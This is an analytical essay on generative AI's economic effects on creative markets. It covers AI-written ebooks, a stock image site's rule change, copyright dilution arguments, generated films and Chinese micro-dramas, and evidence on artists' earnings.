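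A few AI-heavy books sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's commission. Other writers rely on volume. A romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. Buyers were not told whether any of the books in the study contained AI text, so these sales do not show that readers would knowingly choose it.

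Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI-heavy books are diluting the market. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

These multiples exaggerate the effect of AI because the sample contains no books from before 2023. In the first quarter, every title was new. Three years later, many were past their peak, which would have lowered revenue per title even if nobody had used AI. AI-heavy books also account for only a minority of the extra titles. The number of books released since the start of 2023 grew 38-fold, but books without any AI text would alone have produced about 24-fold growth.

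It is fairer to compare what books earned in their first three months. By this measure, revenue per selling title rose in 2024 but by 2025 had fallen below its 2023 level. Among books with no AI text, it fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight groups of genres, so the overall decline can't come only from poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

### Why the link to human authors' losses is uncertain

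Human authors' earnings fell as AI books spread, but Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this as an association because their data can't establish that AI books caused the decline. Readers may have turned to other genres or entertainment. The number of human-written books also grew, and those books compete with one another.

The strongest evidence against a general slump comes from fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived last and spread least. In these genres, revenue per book rose by 35 percent among books without AI text. But this is only one group of genres, and fantasy may have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

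Books without AI text held 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months where AI-heavy books were rarest, and 63 percent where AI-heavy books were most common. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a book without AI text can drop out of the top 25 without losing any readers if an AI-heavy book attracts new ones.

The group of authors who avoid AI may also have changed. Reimers and Waldfogel's evidence suggests that less successful authors used AI the most, and their departure from the group should have raised its average revenue. The fall in revenue is therefore harder to dismiss than if successful authors had left, which would have lowered the average even if nobody lost any readers.

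Kindle Unlimited may intensify competition, since subscribers pay nothing extra to try another book. In genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles, human books' lead over AI-heavy ones, as a share of sales, was 8.5 percentage points smaller. But these genres differ in other ways, and the sales data do not separate loans from purchases.

A more convincing test would compare similar markets in which a seller allowed AI work in some and banned it in others.

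### A stock image site changes its rules

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found a test of this kind on a site with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the site began accepting generated images of ordinary subjects, such as tennis balls, if artists labelled them. It still banned generated images of real brands, such as Starbucks, mainly because of copyright concerns.

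Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brand names. They used the difference-in-differences method that Koenig applied to television stations, with pictures of brands as the comparison group. All images cost the same, so sellers of generated images could not attract customers with lower prices.

Goldberg presented updated results in May 2026, according to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The estimates have changed a good deal, but in both versions the market grew while human work lost ground:

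| Effect of allowing generated images | 2025 paper | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Artists who post human-made images | −23% | −29% |
| New human-made images | about −13% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | Fell substantially | −28% |
| Average quality of images | +2% | +10% |

On the 2026 figures, a market that used to sell 100 human-made images would now sell 72 human-made images and 110 generated ones. Human artists would lose 28 sales, so only about a quarter of the generated sales would replace human ones, and the rest would be additional. Some of those additional sales may have come from rival sites, in which case artists on those sites lost sales too.

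The loss of 28 sales came mostly from customers buying generated images instead of human-made ones. Artists receive a third of the price of each image a customer licenses, so sales of generated images do not reduce the payment for a human-made one, whereas extra plays under pro rata payment reduce the payment for every play. Many customers bought generated images even though the images were labeled and could be filtered out.

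Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a program on older images to predict which pictures would sell. A rise in quality means new images look more like those that used to sell, not necessarily that they are more original. The quality of human-made images also rose by 2 percent in the update. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg said the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. The remaining artists may also have concentrated on pictures that sell.

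Human artists' output fell most for pictures without people in them. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's legal consent, which may be harder to arrange for a generated face. In some small markets for unusual subjects, almost all new images were generated. The 2025 paper reported that variety had grown by 28 to 35 percent. In the update, generated images clustered around similar subjects and styles, while human artists moved into niches.

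The design is stronger than anything available for books, but Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times. They think most images sell at most once, though. Photographers who gave up on tennis balls could also have switched to brands, which would have increased human output in the comparison group and made the estimated loss too large.

### Did established creators lose work?

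Reimers and Waldfogel find no displacement of authors who were active before AI writing tools spread. Those writers have published more books since 2023, and the latest revision of the paper reports that their output without AI has stayed stable. Goldberg and Lam find that human artists left the market and human output fell. Chakrabarty and colleagues find that human novels earn less.

The two book studies are partly compatible because they measure different things, the number of books released and the income from them. An author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each. Novels also take time to write, so a drop in income in 2024 may not reduce the number of releases until years later.

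The two studies still disagree about demand, since Reimers and Waldfogel also find that human books collect about as many ratings as before. But Reimers and Waldfogel cover all kinds of ebooks, while Chakrabarty and colleagues cover only genre fiction, where readers may switch more easily. Reimers and Waldfogel also average the logarithm of the number of ratings, which mainly reflects the typical book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues average revenue, which a few bestsellers can change a lot. If the biggest human bestsellers of 2025 earned less than those of 2023, average revenue could fall while the typical book did as well as before. Neither team followed individual authors' incomes.

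The results for books differ from those for stock images partly because of what the researchers count. Goldberg and Lam stop counting photographers as human artists once they switch to generating pictures, though they may still earn a living on the site. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest this explanation in their January draft. It can't be the whole explanation if established authors have also kept up their output without AI.

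Differences in what customers want probably explain much of the remaining gap. Someone who needs a picture of road rage for an article wants one that fits and seldom cares who made it. Readers often follow an author or a series and build up consumption capital, which gives established authors some protection that stock photographers lack. Reimers and Waldfogel cite another study of images, by Kim, Jin and Lee, which found that established creators of anime- and manga-style art produced less after an image generator launched.

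### The market-dilution argument in US copyright law

Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models. The companies usually reply that this was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

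In the simplest cases, a copy harms the market for the original by replacing it, as a pirated edition does. A generated romance that copies no sentences does not replace any particular novel in this way. According to the dilution argument, courts should still count the harm if a company copies novels to build a tool that floods the market with competing ones. Competition alone is legal. The alleged infringement is the copying during training, and lost sales are a reason not to excuse it as fair use.

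The US Copyright Office endorsed this argument in a 2025 report on AI training. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same year, Judge Vince Chhabria said that market dilution could determine the outcome of such cases. He still ruled for Meta on fair use because the plaintiffs had not supplied evidence of dilution. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same federal court had rejected a similar argument. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

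Chhabria wanted to know whether generated and human books compete in the same markets, how much this reduces sales of human books, and whether the effect will grow as models improve. Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, set out to answer these questions and show that the two kinds of book compete for the same top places and that AI-heavy books' share of sales is rising. They have not established how many sales human authors lost, because that requires estimating what those authors would have sold without the AI books. Goldberg and Lam estimate a 28 percent loss, but for pictures on a single site.

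Authors would also have to show that the losses affected books like their own. Chhabria thought generated books would probably do little harm to sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. An average loss across all self-published fiction would be weak evidence about a famous novelist's sales.

None of the three studies tests whether a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sell equally well. If it could, the flood would have happened without the disputed copying. Pangram also detects AI text without showing which company's model wrote it, so the losses in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample are hard to assign to one defendant.

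Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the wording of bestsellers with that of existing books. They looked for phrases of at least five words that occur in no more than five books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 highest-earning books without AI text and 19.1 percent in award-winning fiction. This shows that successful AI-heavy novels share more rare phrases with earlier books than the other two groups do, but not that they copied any particular book. The dilution argument does not depend on this overlap, because an original generated novel could also take readers from one written by a person.

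AI companies can point to Reimers and Waldfogel's findings that readers gained and established authors kept publishing, but neither finding rules out that authors lost income. Both sides could cite Goldberg and Lam's results, because generated images both expanded the market and took sales from human artists.

### How far the results carry over

In both self-published fiction and streamed music, anyone can upload a work at little cost under an invented name, and rankings and recommendations shape what people find. Yet AI-heavy novels reached about 20 percent of sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, while generated music earns about 0.3 percent of Spotify's royalties. Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The book sample leaves out books published before 2023 and nearly all books from traditional publishers, whereas Spotify's royalties cover decades of hits and all the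 major-label stars. Among newly released tracks that became modest hits on Spotify, about one in ten was generated, which is much closer to the figures for books.

Readers of genre fiction also need new material more often than music fans do, because most people finish a romance and look for another but may play a favourite song for years. An author who uses AI to release a book every month can meet that demand, while a singer who releases a song every day gains less if fans keep replaying the old ones. Results for books may therefore overstate the threat to musicians with loyal audiences.

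Losses also spread differently. A novelist who sells individual ebooks loses income only if readers buy fewer copies or the price falls, because her income does not come from a shared royalty pool.

The findings on stock images apply best to music libraries and stock footage, where customers also want something suitable and rarely follow the person who made it. A composer of music for training videos is in much the same position as a photographer who sells stock photos of tennis balls. A touring band is in a different position because its fans want to hear that particular band.

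Film and television differ most from the markets for books and stock images. One person with a text generator can upload a finished novel, but a feature film requires many scenes that fit together. Cinemas and subscription television services also choose what to offer, so people can't flood them with uploads as they can Amazon. Online video platforms let anyone upload, so they are the closest equivalent to Amazon's bookshop.

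## Does generated video compete with films and television series?

Generated video competes with films and series mainly for the time people spend on their phones. The best evidence comes from China, where platforms released about half a million generated short series in the first ten months of 2026. Generated films have sold very few cinema tickets.

Film is harder to flood with generated work than music, because cinemas and subscription services choose what to show. Distributors also have to persuade people to spend about two hours watching a film, and for a wide release, marketing can cost nearly as much as production. Making a film costs far more than making a song, and much of that money pays for things a generator can't supply.

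### What a film budget pays for

Producers divide a budget at an imaginary line. The costs above it are the story rights, script, producers, director and leading actors. The costs below it are the crew, sets, costumes and locations, followed by editing, effects and music. Insurance, overheads and a reserve for emergencies are added to these, and marketing has a separate budget.

Suppose a studio budgets $100 million to make a film and $80 million to market it, and AI could cut its effects costs by 60 percent. These figures are invented, but the saving is close to what one company in Hangzhou claims. The company films real actors and uses AI afterwards, which saves nearly 60 percent of its effects and location costs, according to Qianlong's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026).

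| Item | Conventional film | With generation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story rights and script | $5 million | $5 million | 0% |
| Producers, director and leading actors | $30 million | $30 million | 0% |
| Crew, sets, costumes and locations | $30 million | $18 million | 40% |
| Visual effects | $20 million | $8 million | 60% |
| Editing, sound and music | $5 million | $4 million | 20% |
| Insurance, overheads and reserve | $10 million | $7 million | 30% |
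| Marketing | $80 million | $80 million | 0% |
| Total | $180 million | $152 million | 16% |

The saving on the whole film is

$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

where $w_i$ is an item's share of total spending and $c_i$ is the fraction of its cost that generation removes. Effects are 11 percent of spending, so a 60 percent saving on them takes only about 7 percent off the total. If the studio keeps half of each ticket's price, the film now has to sell $304 million of tickets to recover its costs, instead of $360 million. Even if production cost nothing, the studio would still have to spend $80 million on marketing.

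A producer could save more by leaving out the stars. Their effect on revenue is smaller than it looks, according to the research on film stars. But a film with an unknown cast is harder to market, so it may need a bigger campaign.

When a cheap series has unknown actors, no expensive rights and little advertising, nearly all of its budget goes to below-the-line costs such as crew, sets and equipment. Generation can remove most of those costs, which helps explain why short dramas switched to AI long before feature films did.

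### What generators can do and what a minute costs

Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) lists Kling, Seedance, Vidu and Hailuo as Chinese video generators that professionals use. Kling had more than 100 million users by June 2026. Producers can now generate actors, voices and scenery, and AI also helps with storyboards, dubbing and translation.

Producers can generate a polished two-minute episode, but when they join clips into a longer story, faces and backgrounds still change and the plot develops gaps. The same instruction can also produce a different picture each time, so staff regenerate a shot until they get a usable one, which Chinese producers call "drawing cards". According to Qianlong, some companies told China National Radio that these repeated attempts had made the low cost of AI an illusion, and they went back to filming 90 percent of each new drama with real actors.

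The science-fiction series *Guixu*, which has had 100 million views, gives a good idea of what a successful generated series costs. Its creator, who worked alone and had no formal film training, made 12 episodes of about eight minutes each. Computing cost about 2,000 yuan ($300) per minute of finished video, or about 192,000 yuan for all 96 minutes. The reported budget was 200,000 yuan, so it seems to include little or nothing for the creator's own time.

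At $300 a minute, generated video costs tens of thousands of times as much as a generated song, which costs less than a cent a minute. That price is high enough to discourage people from uploading thousands of series in the hope that one succeeds, as they do with songs. But it is tiny by the standards of film. Two hours would cost $36,000 in computing, while the $100 million film had a production budget of more than $800,000 a minute.

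### Generated films in cinemas and online

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science-fiction thriller about an archaeologist, opened in Chinese cinemas on 23 October 2026. AI generated all its actors, voices and backdrops, but the film took nearly 100 people more than two years and cost over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), according to The New Indian Express's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026). At *Guixu*'s rate, two hours of video would have cost about 240,000 yuan, so most of the money probably went to paying people, though older generators may have cost more to run.

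Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings of the film for its first day. By that morning, advance ticket sales had reached 80,000 yuan. The cheapest ticket cost 20 yuan, so at most 4,000 had been sold, fewer than one for every two screenings. Xinhua reports that the film had earned about 1.8 million yuan by 11 November. That is less than a fifth of what the film cost, and cinemas keep part of the revenue.

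*Sanxingdui* had plenty of screens, so gatekeepers did not cause its failure. But one flop cannot show whether audiences objected to generated actors or just to this film, since most conventional films lose money in cinemas too. A woman who saw a free preview said she would not have paid for a ticket, but might pay for a generated film that matched *Avatar*. Her standard is high, but *Sanxingdui* cost about as much to see as other films and took as much of the viewer's time, so it had to be at least as good. Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film quoted in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026), thinks such films may do better on streaming services.

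iQiyi, one of China's three big subscription video services, has already had some success with them. It released eight generated films online in the third quarter of 2026. Three of them, from the established supernatural series *Soul Ferry*, together brought in more than 14 million yuan, according to 冬晔 (2026), in *爱奇艺重回Non-GAAP运营盈利*, an article on the business site Yicai. Each recovered its production cost within a week. iQiyi has not said what the films cost, and it chose its three best examples. They also had an advantage that *Sanxingdui* lacked, because viewers already knew the series.

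The first test in the United States is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a set of science-fiction stories. Generative AI created every image in it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that about 31 people made it and that it opened on 4 December in one Los Angeles cinema. The Academy has ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar. Big cinema chains will not show it until late January (Brooks, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, 2026), so there are no meaningful sales figures yet.

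Zack London, the director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, built a following with generated clips on the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, compares him with YouTube creators who recently had surprise hits in cinemas. If the film succeeds, it will show that fans of a human director accept generated images, but not that an unknown film-maker with the same tools could fill a cinema. The film also consists of separate stories, so it doesn't have to keep the same characters consistent for two hours.

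### Half a million short dramas

A short drama, or micro-drama, is a series for phone screens, with episodes that usually last a minute or two. Xinhua reports that China's regulator counted about 550,000 new ones in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for 2025. AI made more than 94 percent of them.

Some small teams have been very successful. Six people, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, made *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which modern soldiers land in medieval China. They released 1,000 episodes in under three months, which drew more than 4 billion views. Three people in their twenties made *The Inverse Zone*, a monster mystery, and its first three episodes each received over a million likes (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*).

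The episodes last under two minutes, so four billion views would amount to at most 133 million hours, even if every viewer watched to the end. Netflix's leading series had 454 million hours of viewing in the first half of 2026.

Of the 221,900 generated series released on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in the first half of 2026, only 2,886 reached 50 million views, according to *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (旭日东升6831, 2026). The research firm DataEye treats 50 million views as the point where a series breaks even. By this measure, 98.7 percent lose money, though a series that cost a few thousand dollars surely needs fewer views than one that cost ten times as much.

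Cheap production has created a new winner-take-all market in which nearly all the winners are generated. Of those 2,886 series, 1,055 passed 100 million views. Counting only the last mark each series passed, the 2,886 together had at least 197 billion of the 516 billion total views. The top 1.3 percent of series therefore got at least 38 percent of the views.

Revenue has not kept up with the number of series. Officials say the market exceeded 100 billion yuan in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*), and an industry report projects more than 120 billion for 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*). If releases continue at the same pace, revenue per new series will fall by 94 percent, from about 3 million yuan to 180,000. The two totals may not cover the same things, and older series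 earn some of the money, but no plausible correction would remove so large a fall. This is a much clearer case of dilution than anything in music.

Competition has also shifted much of the savings from producers to the platforms that buy these series. A producer in Los Angeles estimated that a live-action short drama costs at least $200,000, while a generated one for foreign audiences costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan ($4,500 to $7,500). 旭日东升6831 reports that platforms used to pay about that much for a generated series, but some now pay 10,000 to 20,000 yuan and others have stopped buying. At those prices, a producer loses money on any series that sells to only one platform.

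Live-action short dramas have lost business but not disappeared. The same article says the number of crews at Hengdian, China's largest film studio complex, fell by at least half in early 2026, but its own figures make that doubtful. Hengdian received 4,016 crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026, only 10 percent fewer per month than in 2025. The number could have halved only if about three-quarters of the 2025 crews came before June. By June 2026, live-action shoots at Hengdian were recovering, according to Qianlong. *Screen Time*, an American live-action series by Issa Rae made for phones, has had more than 150 million views.

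Chinese rules require labels on AI dramas, so many viewers presumably know that the dramas are AI-generated. In *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), an actress who lost most of her work to AI says she is "obsessed" with the new series and falls asleep listening to them. She is only one viewer, but hundreds of billions of views suggest that audiences for this kind of entertainment don't strongly prefer human-made work.

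### Do studios save money or buy more spectacle?

Studios and streaming services also use AI in films with real actors. Ganglani reports that Ben Affleck said he used it for "lots of things" in *Animals*, a crime thriller that Netflix released in October 2026, but would not say which. Such secrecy makes savings hard to measure, but it is understandable, since Martin Scorsese was criticised just for working with an AI company on storyboards.

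The savings companies report usually cover one task. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Netflix, says that drawing the frames between key poses used to take the Japanese animation studio K&K Design a week and now takes four or five hours. People still draw the key poses and correct the results. Most estimates for whole productions come from short dramas. Xinhua says a premium AI short drama costs about a tenth as much as a live-action one, while a director quoted by 旭日东升6831 puts the saving at 70 to 80 percent.

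When effects become cheaper, a studio can either cut its budget or buy more effects. In the earlier example, the studio could spend $8 million on the effects it had planned, or still spend $20 million and get two and a half times as many. If audiences respond strongly to spectacle, rival studios will push each other towards the second choice. This would be another of the quality races that Bakker describes.

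Davies and colleagues report that employment and wages in film effects rose even as computers made individual effects much cheaper. They cite a forecast that the effects industry will grow from $10.8 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2030. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said AI had helped the makers of the Argentine series *The Eternaut* finish a scene of a collapsing building ten times faster than usual. He said the series could not have afforded the scene otherwise, so in this case AI made an extra scene possible rather than reducing the budget.

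iQiyi seems to be doing some of both. About 20 of its long dramas in production combine filmed actors with generated material, and its spending on content fell 13 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But AI was not the only reason. The service also released less and bought more series under deals that pay producers according to how well they do, which moves the initial cost to the producer. Its chief executive, Gong Yu, plans to make fewer programmes in-house and concentrate on the likely hits, so cheaper production could leave the biggest shows with a larger share of the money.

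Viewers sometimes notice when producers use AI as a shortcut. Scenery in *嫁金钗*, a historical drama broadcast in November 2026, still had an AI watermark, according to Huxiu's *爱奇艺，再不努力就退了* (2026). Such a mistake matters little in a free two-minute episode, but it can badly hurt a series that people pay for because it looks expensive.

### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is a generated character that a company presents as an actor and can use in many productions. The company Particle6 introduced the best-known one, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival in September 2025 and said that talent agencies were interested. According to *Dream machine*, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on the work of real performers. The British union Equity also objected.

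A studio that replaces a star with a synthetic performer saves the star's fee but loses the star's following. Chinese companies buy permanent rights to an actor's face for 100 to 1,500 yuan ($15 to $220), according to Qianlong, whereas a film star earns millions because audiences know the face and the person behind it. A synthetic performer could become famous, as cartoon characters do, and its owner would then keep the fee. Until then, anyone with a similar generator can make a substitute, so the character is worth very little.

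Norwood drew plenty of publicity, which may help, but it was about whether she should exist and doesn't show that people want to see her next film. No film led by a synthetic performer has yet succeeded in cinemas.

### Competition for viewing time

Short dramas can draw viewing time away from films even if viewers think the films are better. Hongguo, a free short-drama app owned by ByteDance, had 430 million monthly users in September 2026. The research firm QuestMobile estimates that users spent an average of 832 billion minutes a month on the app in July and August. That was 3.8 times the combined total for iQiyi, Tencent Video and Youku, Huxiu reports. It equals about 14 billion hours a month, compared with a worldwide average of about 16 billion for Netflix in the first half of the year.

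QuestMobile also reports 151 minutes of use a day. This seems to count only the days when people open the app, because dividing the total time among all monthly users gives about an hour a day. Either way, that is a lot of time to take from other activities.

Viewing of long dramas fell over the same period. The 20 most-watched had 10.6 billion views in the third quarter of 2026, 27 percent fewer than a year earlier. The number of new long dramas fell 44 percent, to 90. Fewer releases could explain part of the drop by reducing the chances of a big hit, but they did not lower the total directly, because the comparison covers 20 titles in both years.

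iQiyi's finances are weaker evidence. Its revenue fell 10 percent in that quarter, but nearly 70 percent of the decline came from film distribution and other businesses such as games. Subscription revenue fell 6 percent. The company blamed a lighter release schedule, according to 朝阳资本论 (2026), in *爱奇艺等不到狂飙了*, and its annual revenue had been falling since 2023, well before generated series became common. Short dramas may have contributed to that decline, but at first nearly all of them had human actors.

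Hongguo's total also includes live-action dramas, and neither ByteDance nor QuestMobile has published the share of viewing that goes to generated ones. On Douyin, generated dramas had more than 200 billion views in September 2026, up from an average of 86 billion a month in the first half of the year. It is not known how much of this viewing replaced live-action short dramas, long dramas or other uses of a phone.

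State broadcasters have responded by making AI dramas themselves, according to Yicai Global's *China's State-Owned Broadcasters Turn to AI Dramas* (2026). Producers are also still planning long dramas. They filed plans for 801 television and online dramas in the first eight months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, Chen reports, though many planned series never appear.

Outside China, online video was already a serious competitor to films and television before video generators worked well. Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, found that YouTube had 13.4 percent of viewing on television sets in July 2025, compared with 8.8 percent for Netflix. Nielsen does not separate generated videos from others. Short dramas earn much less outside China than in it. TikTok paid their makers just over $15 million in April 2026. Only about $2 million of that went to AI dramas, though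 that amount had quadrupled in a month.

### Can cheap video hurt the most popular productions?

No generated work has come close to the audience of a leading Netflix series or a hit film. Cinemas have some protection because the average American buys only about two tickets a year, and someone who plans an evening around a film is unlikely to stay home and watch a two-minute episode instead. In 2026, ticket sales in the United States were well below their 2019 level, but most of the drop came before anyone could generate a watchable film.

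Television series depend more on habit than films do, so they are more exposed. They are also expensive, so a series can remain the most popular of its kind and still lose money. Suppose a drama costs $60 million and brings its service $80 million in subscriptions and advertising. If a free app takes 27 percent of the drama's audience and revenue falls in proportion, the drama brings in about $58 million. The service might cancel it even though no other drama has more viewers. A hit song costs so little to record that it would still make a profit after losing a quarter of its plays.

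In practice, revenue would probably fall less than viewing at first, since people often keep a subscription they use less. AI could also lower the drama's costs. If it saved 28 percent, as it did on the film's production budget in the earlier example, the drama would cost $43 million and make a profit again. Whether cheap video makes the best shows unprofitable therefore depends on whether it takes audiences away faster than AI reduces the cost of those shows. In China, long dramas have lost viewers quickly, while iQiyi, the only one of the three big services to give figures for content spending, has cut that spending by much less.

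## Do losses fall on stars, on the middle or on newcomers?

Some people expect generated work to help stars, because listeners faced with millions of unfamiliar songs may stop searching and return to names they know. Others expect the middle of the market to lose, because generators are best at competent, conventional work. Stars could also lose, because their extra earnings depend on their lead over the next-best competitor, and that lead shrinks if a generator, or a rival using one, nearly matches them. These effects could all occur at once in different parts of the business.

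Listeners have shown little sign so far of retreating to the biggest names. Spotify royalties grew faster in the middle ranks than at the top between 2017 and 2025, although song generators existed for only the last two of those years.

### What the models assume

Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, expects AI to help both ends of the market, by concentrating traffic on top creators and giving niche creators more opportunities. In the model, a work of quality $q$ attracts traffic of

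$$T(q) = \theta q^{\beta}$$

where $\theta$ sets the scale and $\beta$ measures how strongly traffic responds to quality. With $\beta$ at 3, a song of quality 10 gets 37 percent more plays than a song of quality 9.

The prediction about top creators depends on this power function, but it doesn't always give the star a larger share when AI improves everyone's work. If $\beta$ is 2 and two singers have qualities of 10 and 5, the better one gets 80 percent of their combined plays. If AI doubles both qualities, the split stays the same. If AI adds 5 to each, the better singer's share falls to 69 percent. The formula also has no term for taste, so the prediction that niche creators gain is closer to an assumption than a result.

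The "middle-class hollow" in Zhang and Zhang's later model comes from a limit on what AI can do. Making a work of quality $q$ by hand costs $\frac{1}{2}\gamma q^2$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast the cost rises. AI can make works cheaply up to a fixed quality ceiling, but can't make anything better. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the ceiling is 50, a song of quality 50 costs almost nothing to generate, while a song of quality 51 costs 1,300.5 to make by hand. Few buyers would pay that much more for one extra unit of quality.

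The gap would be much smaller if musicians could start from a generated song and improve it. Going from 50 to 51 would then cost only 50.5. Zhang and Zhang rule this out by making creators choose between human work and AI. In their simulation, incomes also fall faster than people can learn new skills, so the market collapses for a while before it partly recovers. The surviving creators compete on ideas instead of technique.

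Luo and colleagues reached their result, that paying creators for training data can increase displacement, by assuming that creators who leave a platform take their data with them. In their main model, the generator's quality is

$$q_{AI} = q_{base} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_H + q_L)$$

where $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the qualities of the two creators. If these are 0.7 and 0.5 and the base is 0.05, the generator has a quality of 0.65. It drops to 0.40 if the weaker creator leaves. The platform therefore protects that creator's sales, unless it can keep the data by paying for it.

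This assumption suits a platform that has to renew its licences or needs a steady supply of new work. If a generator keeps what it has learned, it loses nothing when a creator leaves, and the platform has no reason to protect anyone's sales. Some artists do seem to withhold their work. In 2022, the art site DeviantArt added an image generator and began using members' work as training data by default. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists then published 21 percent fewer works, relative to artists who made physical crafts. They may have been protecting their work or may just have been discouraged.

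Who loses also depends on how the payments are divided. Luo and colleagues' main version splits them equally. If the platform instead pays each creator according to how much their work improves the generator, the better creator gets more money, and a creator whose work adds little may leave altogether.

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that licensing markets penalise originality. They assume that one dominant AI company buys the work and prefers representative examples. In their model, the company pays all creators less than the socially best price, and the gap is largest for the most original. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators together and pay more to the original ones, though they assume it would know exactly what each creator contributed.

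Music stars may escape this penalty. Major labels already bargain for thousands of artists at once, which weakens a dominant buyer's bargaining power. And a company that wants to offer a famous singer's voice pays for what makes that voice different from others.

### What has happened to artists' pay

The broadest evidence comes from *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026, *Journal of Cultural Economics*), which ranks American artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports scores of 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

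Makridis then used difference-in-differences to test whether pay and employment changed more in the exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The data run from 2017 to 2024 and include a household survey that covers freelancers, whom payroll statistics miss.

Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others, with most estimates close to zero and some slightly positive. By some estimates, employment in these occupations grew more slowly in 2023. The clearest change was in hours, which rose from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. People who work longer for the same pay earn less per hour. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that the extra hours may come from more revisions and experiments, and that the gains in pay may come later.

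These results rule out a general collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but they show little about who within an occupation gained or lost. If the lowest-paid composers quit, average pay rises even though nobody gets a raise. Because the method compares artists with one another, it also would not detect a loss that affected all of them equally.

The ranking measures exposure to language models, so it is also a poor guide to the threat from music and video generators. Actors score low, yet Chinese producers now generate entire casts with AI. The data end about a year before generated tracks reached 40 percent of new releases on Spotify. Makridis has said that the estimates are imprecise and cover only the early days of generative AI, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

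Freelance markets react faster, because a client can easily stop posting jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews several studies of freelance platforms. One found that postings for image creation fell by 17 percent because of generative AI. Another, by Hui and colleagues, found that artistic freelancers, including high-quality ones, lost work and earnings after image generators appeared.

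Hui and colleagues' result counts against the idea that only average artists lose. But excellent freelancers aren't stars in the way that famous singers and actors are. Most clients hire freelancers for a task without having heard of them before, so these artists have little of the protection that fans give stars.

### Small jobs are going first

Reports from particular trades are less systematic than Makridis's study but more recent. In Money Today's *AI has not become the 'top composer'* (2026), Jin Myeong-yong, a South Korean music director with more than 20 years' experience in games, television drama and animation, says that makers of big games still commission and pay for music as before, but that small and independent developers inquire less often. Some now generate a draft with AI and hire a composer only to fix it, which makes it hard to agree on a fair fee or decide who owns the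 result.

Game music has to change with what the player does, for example when a fight begins, so large studios want someone who will keep revising it throughout development. A simple background track doesn't need those revisions. This is only Jin's account, but the same division between large and small commissions would explain why average pay has held up.

In Singapore, some studios that produce music and voiceovers for clients say project budgets have fallen by up to 60 percent, according to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026). That is the largest fall, so the typical one was smaller.

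Session musicians are losing some work recording demos, the rough versions that songwriters play to publishers and singers. In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a songwriter describes turning a home recording into a polished demo with a $15 Suno subscription. The same quality would once have required a producer, several musicians, a couple of days and thousands of dollars. Suno advertises its studio software as removing "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*.

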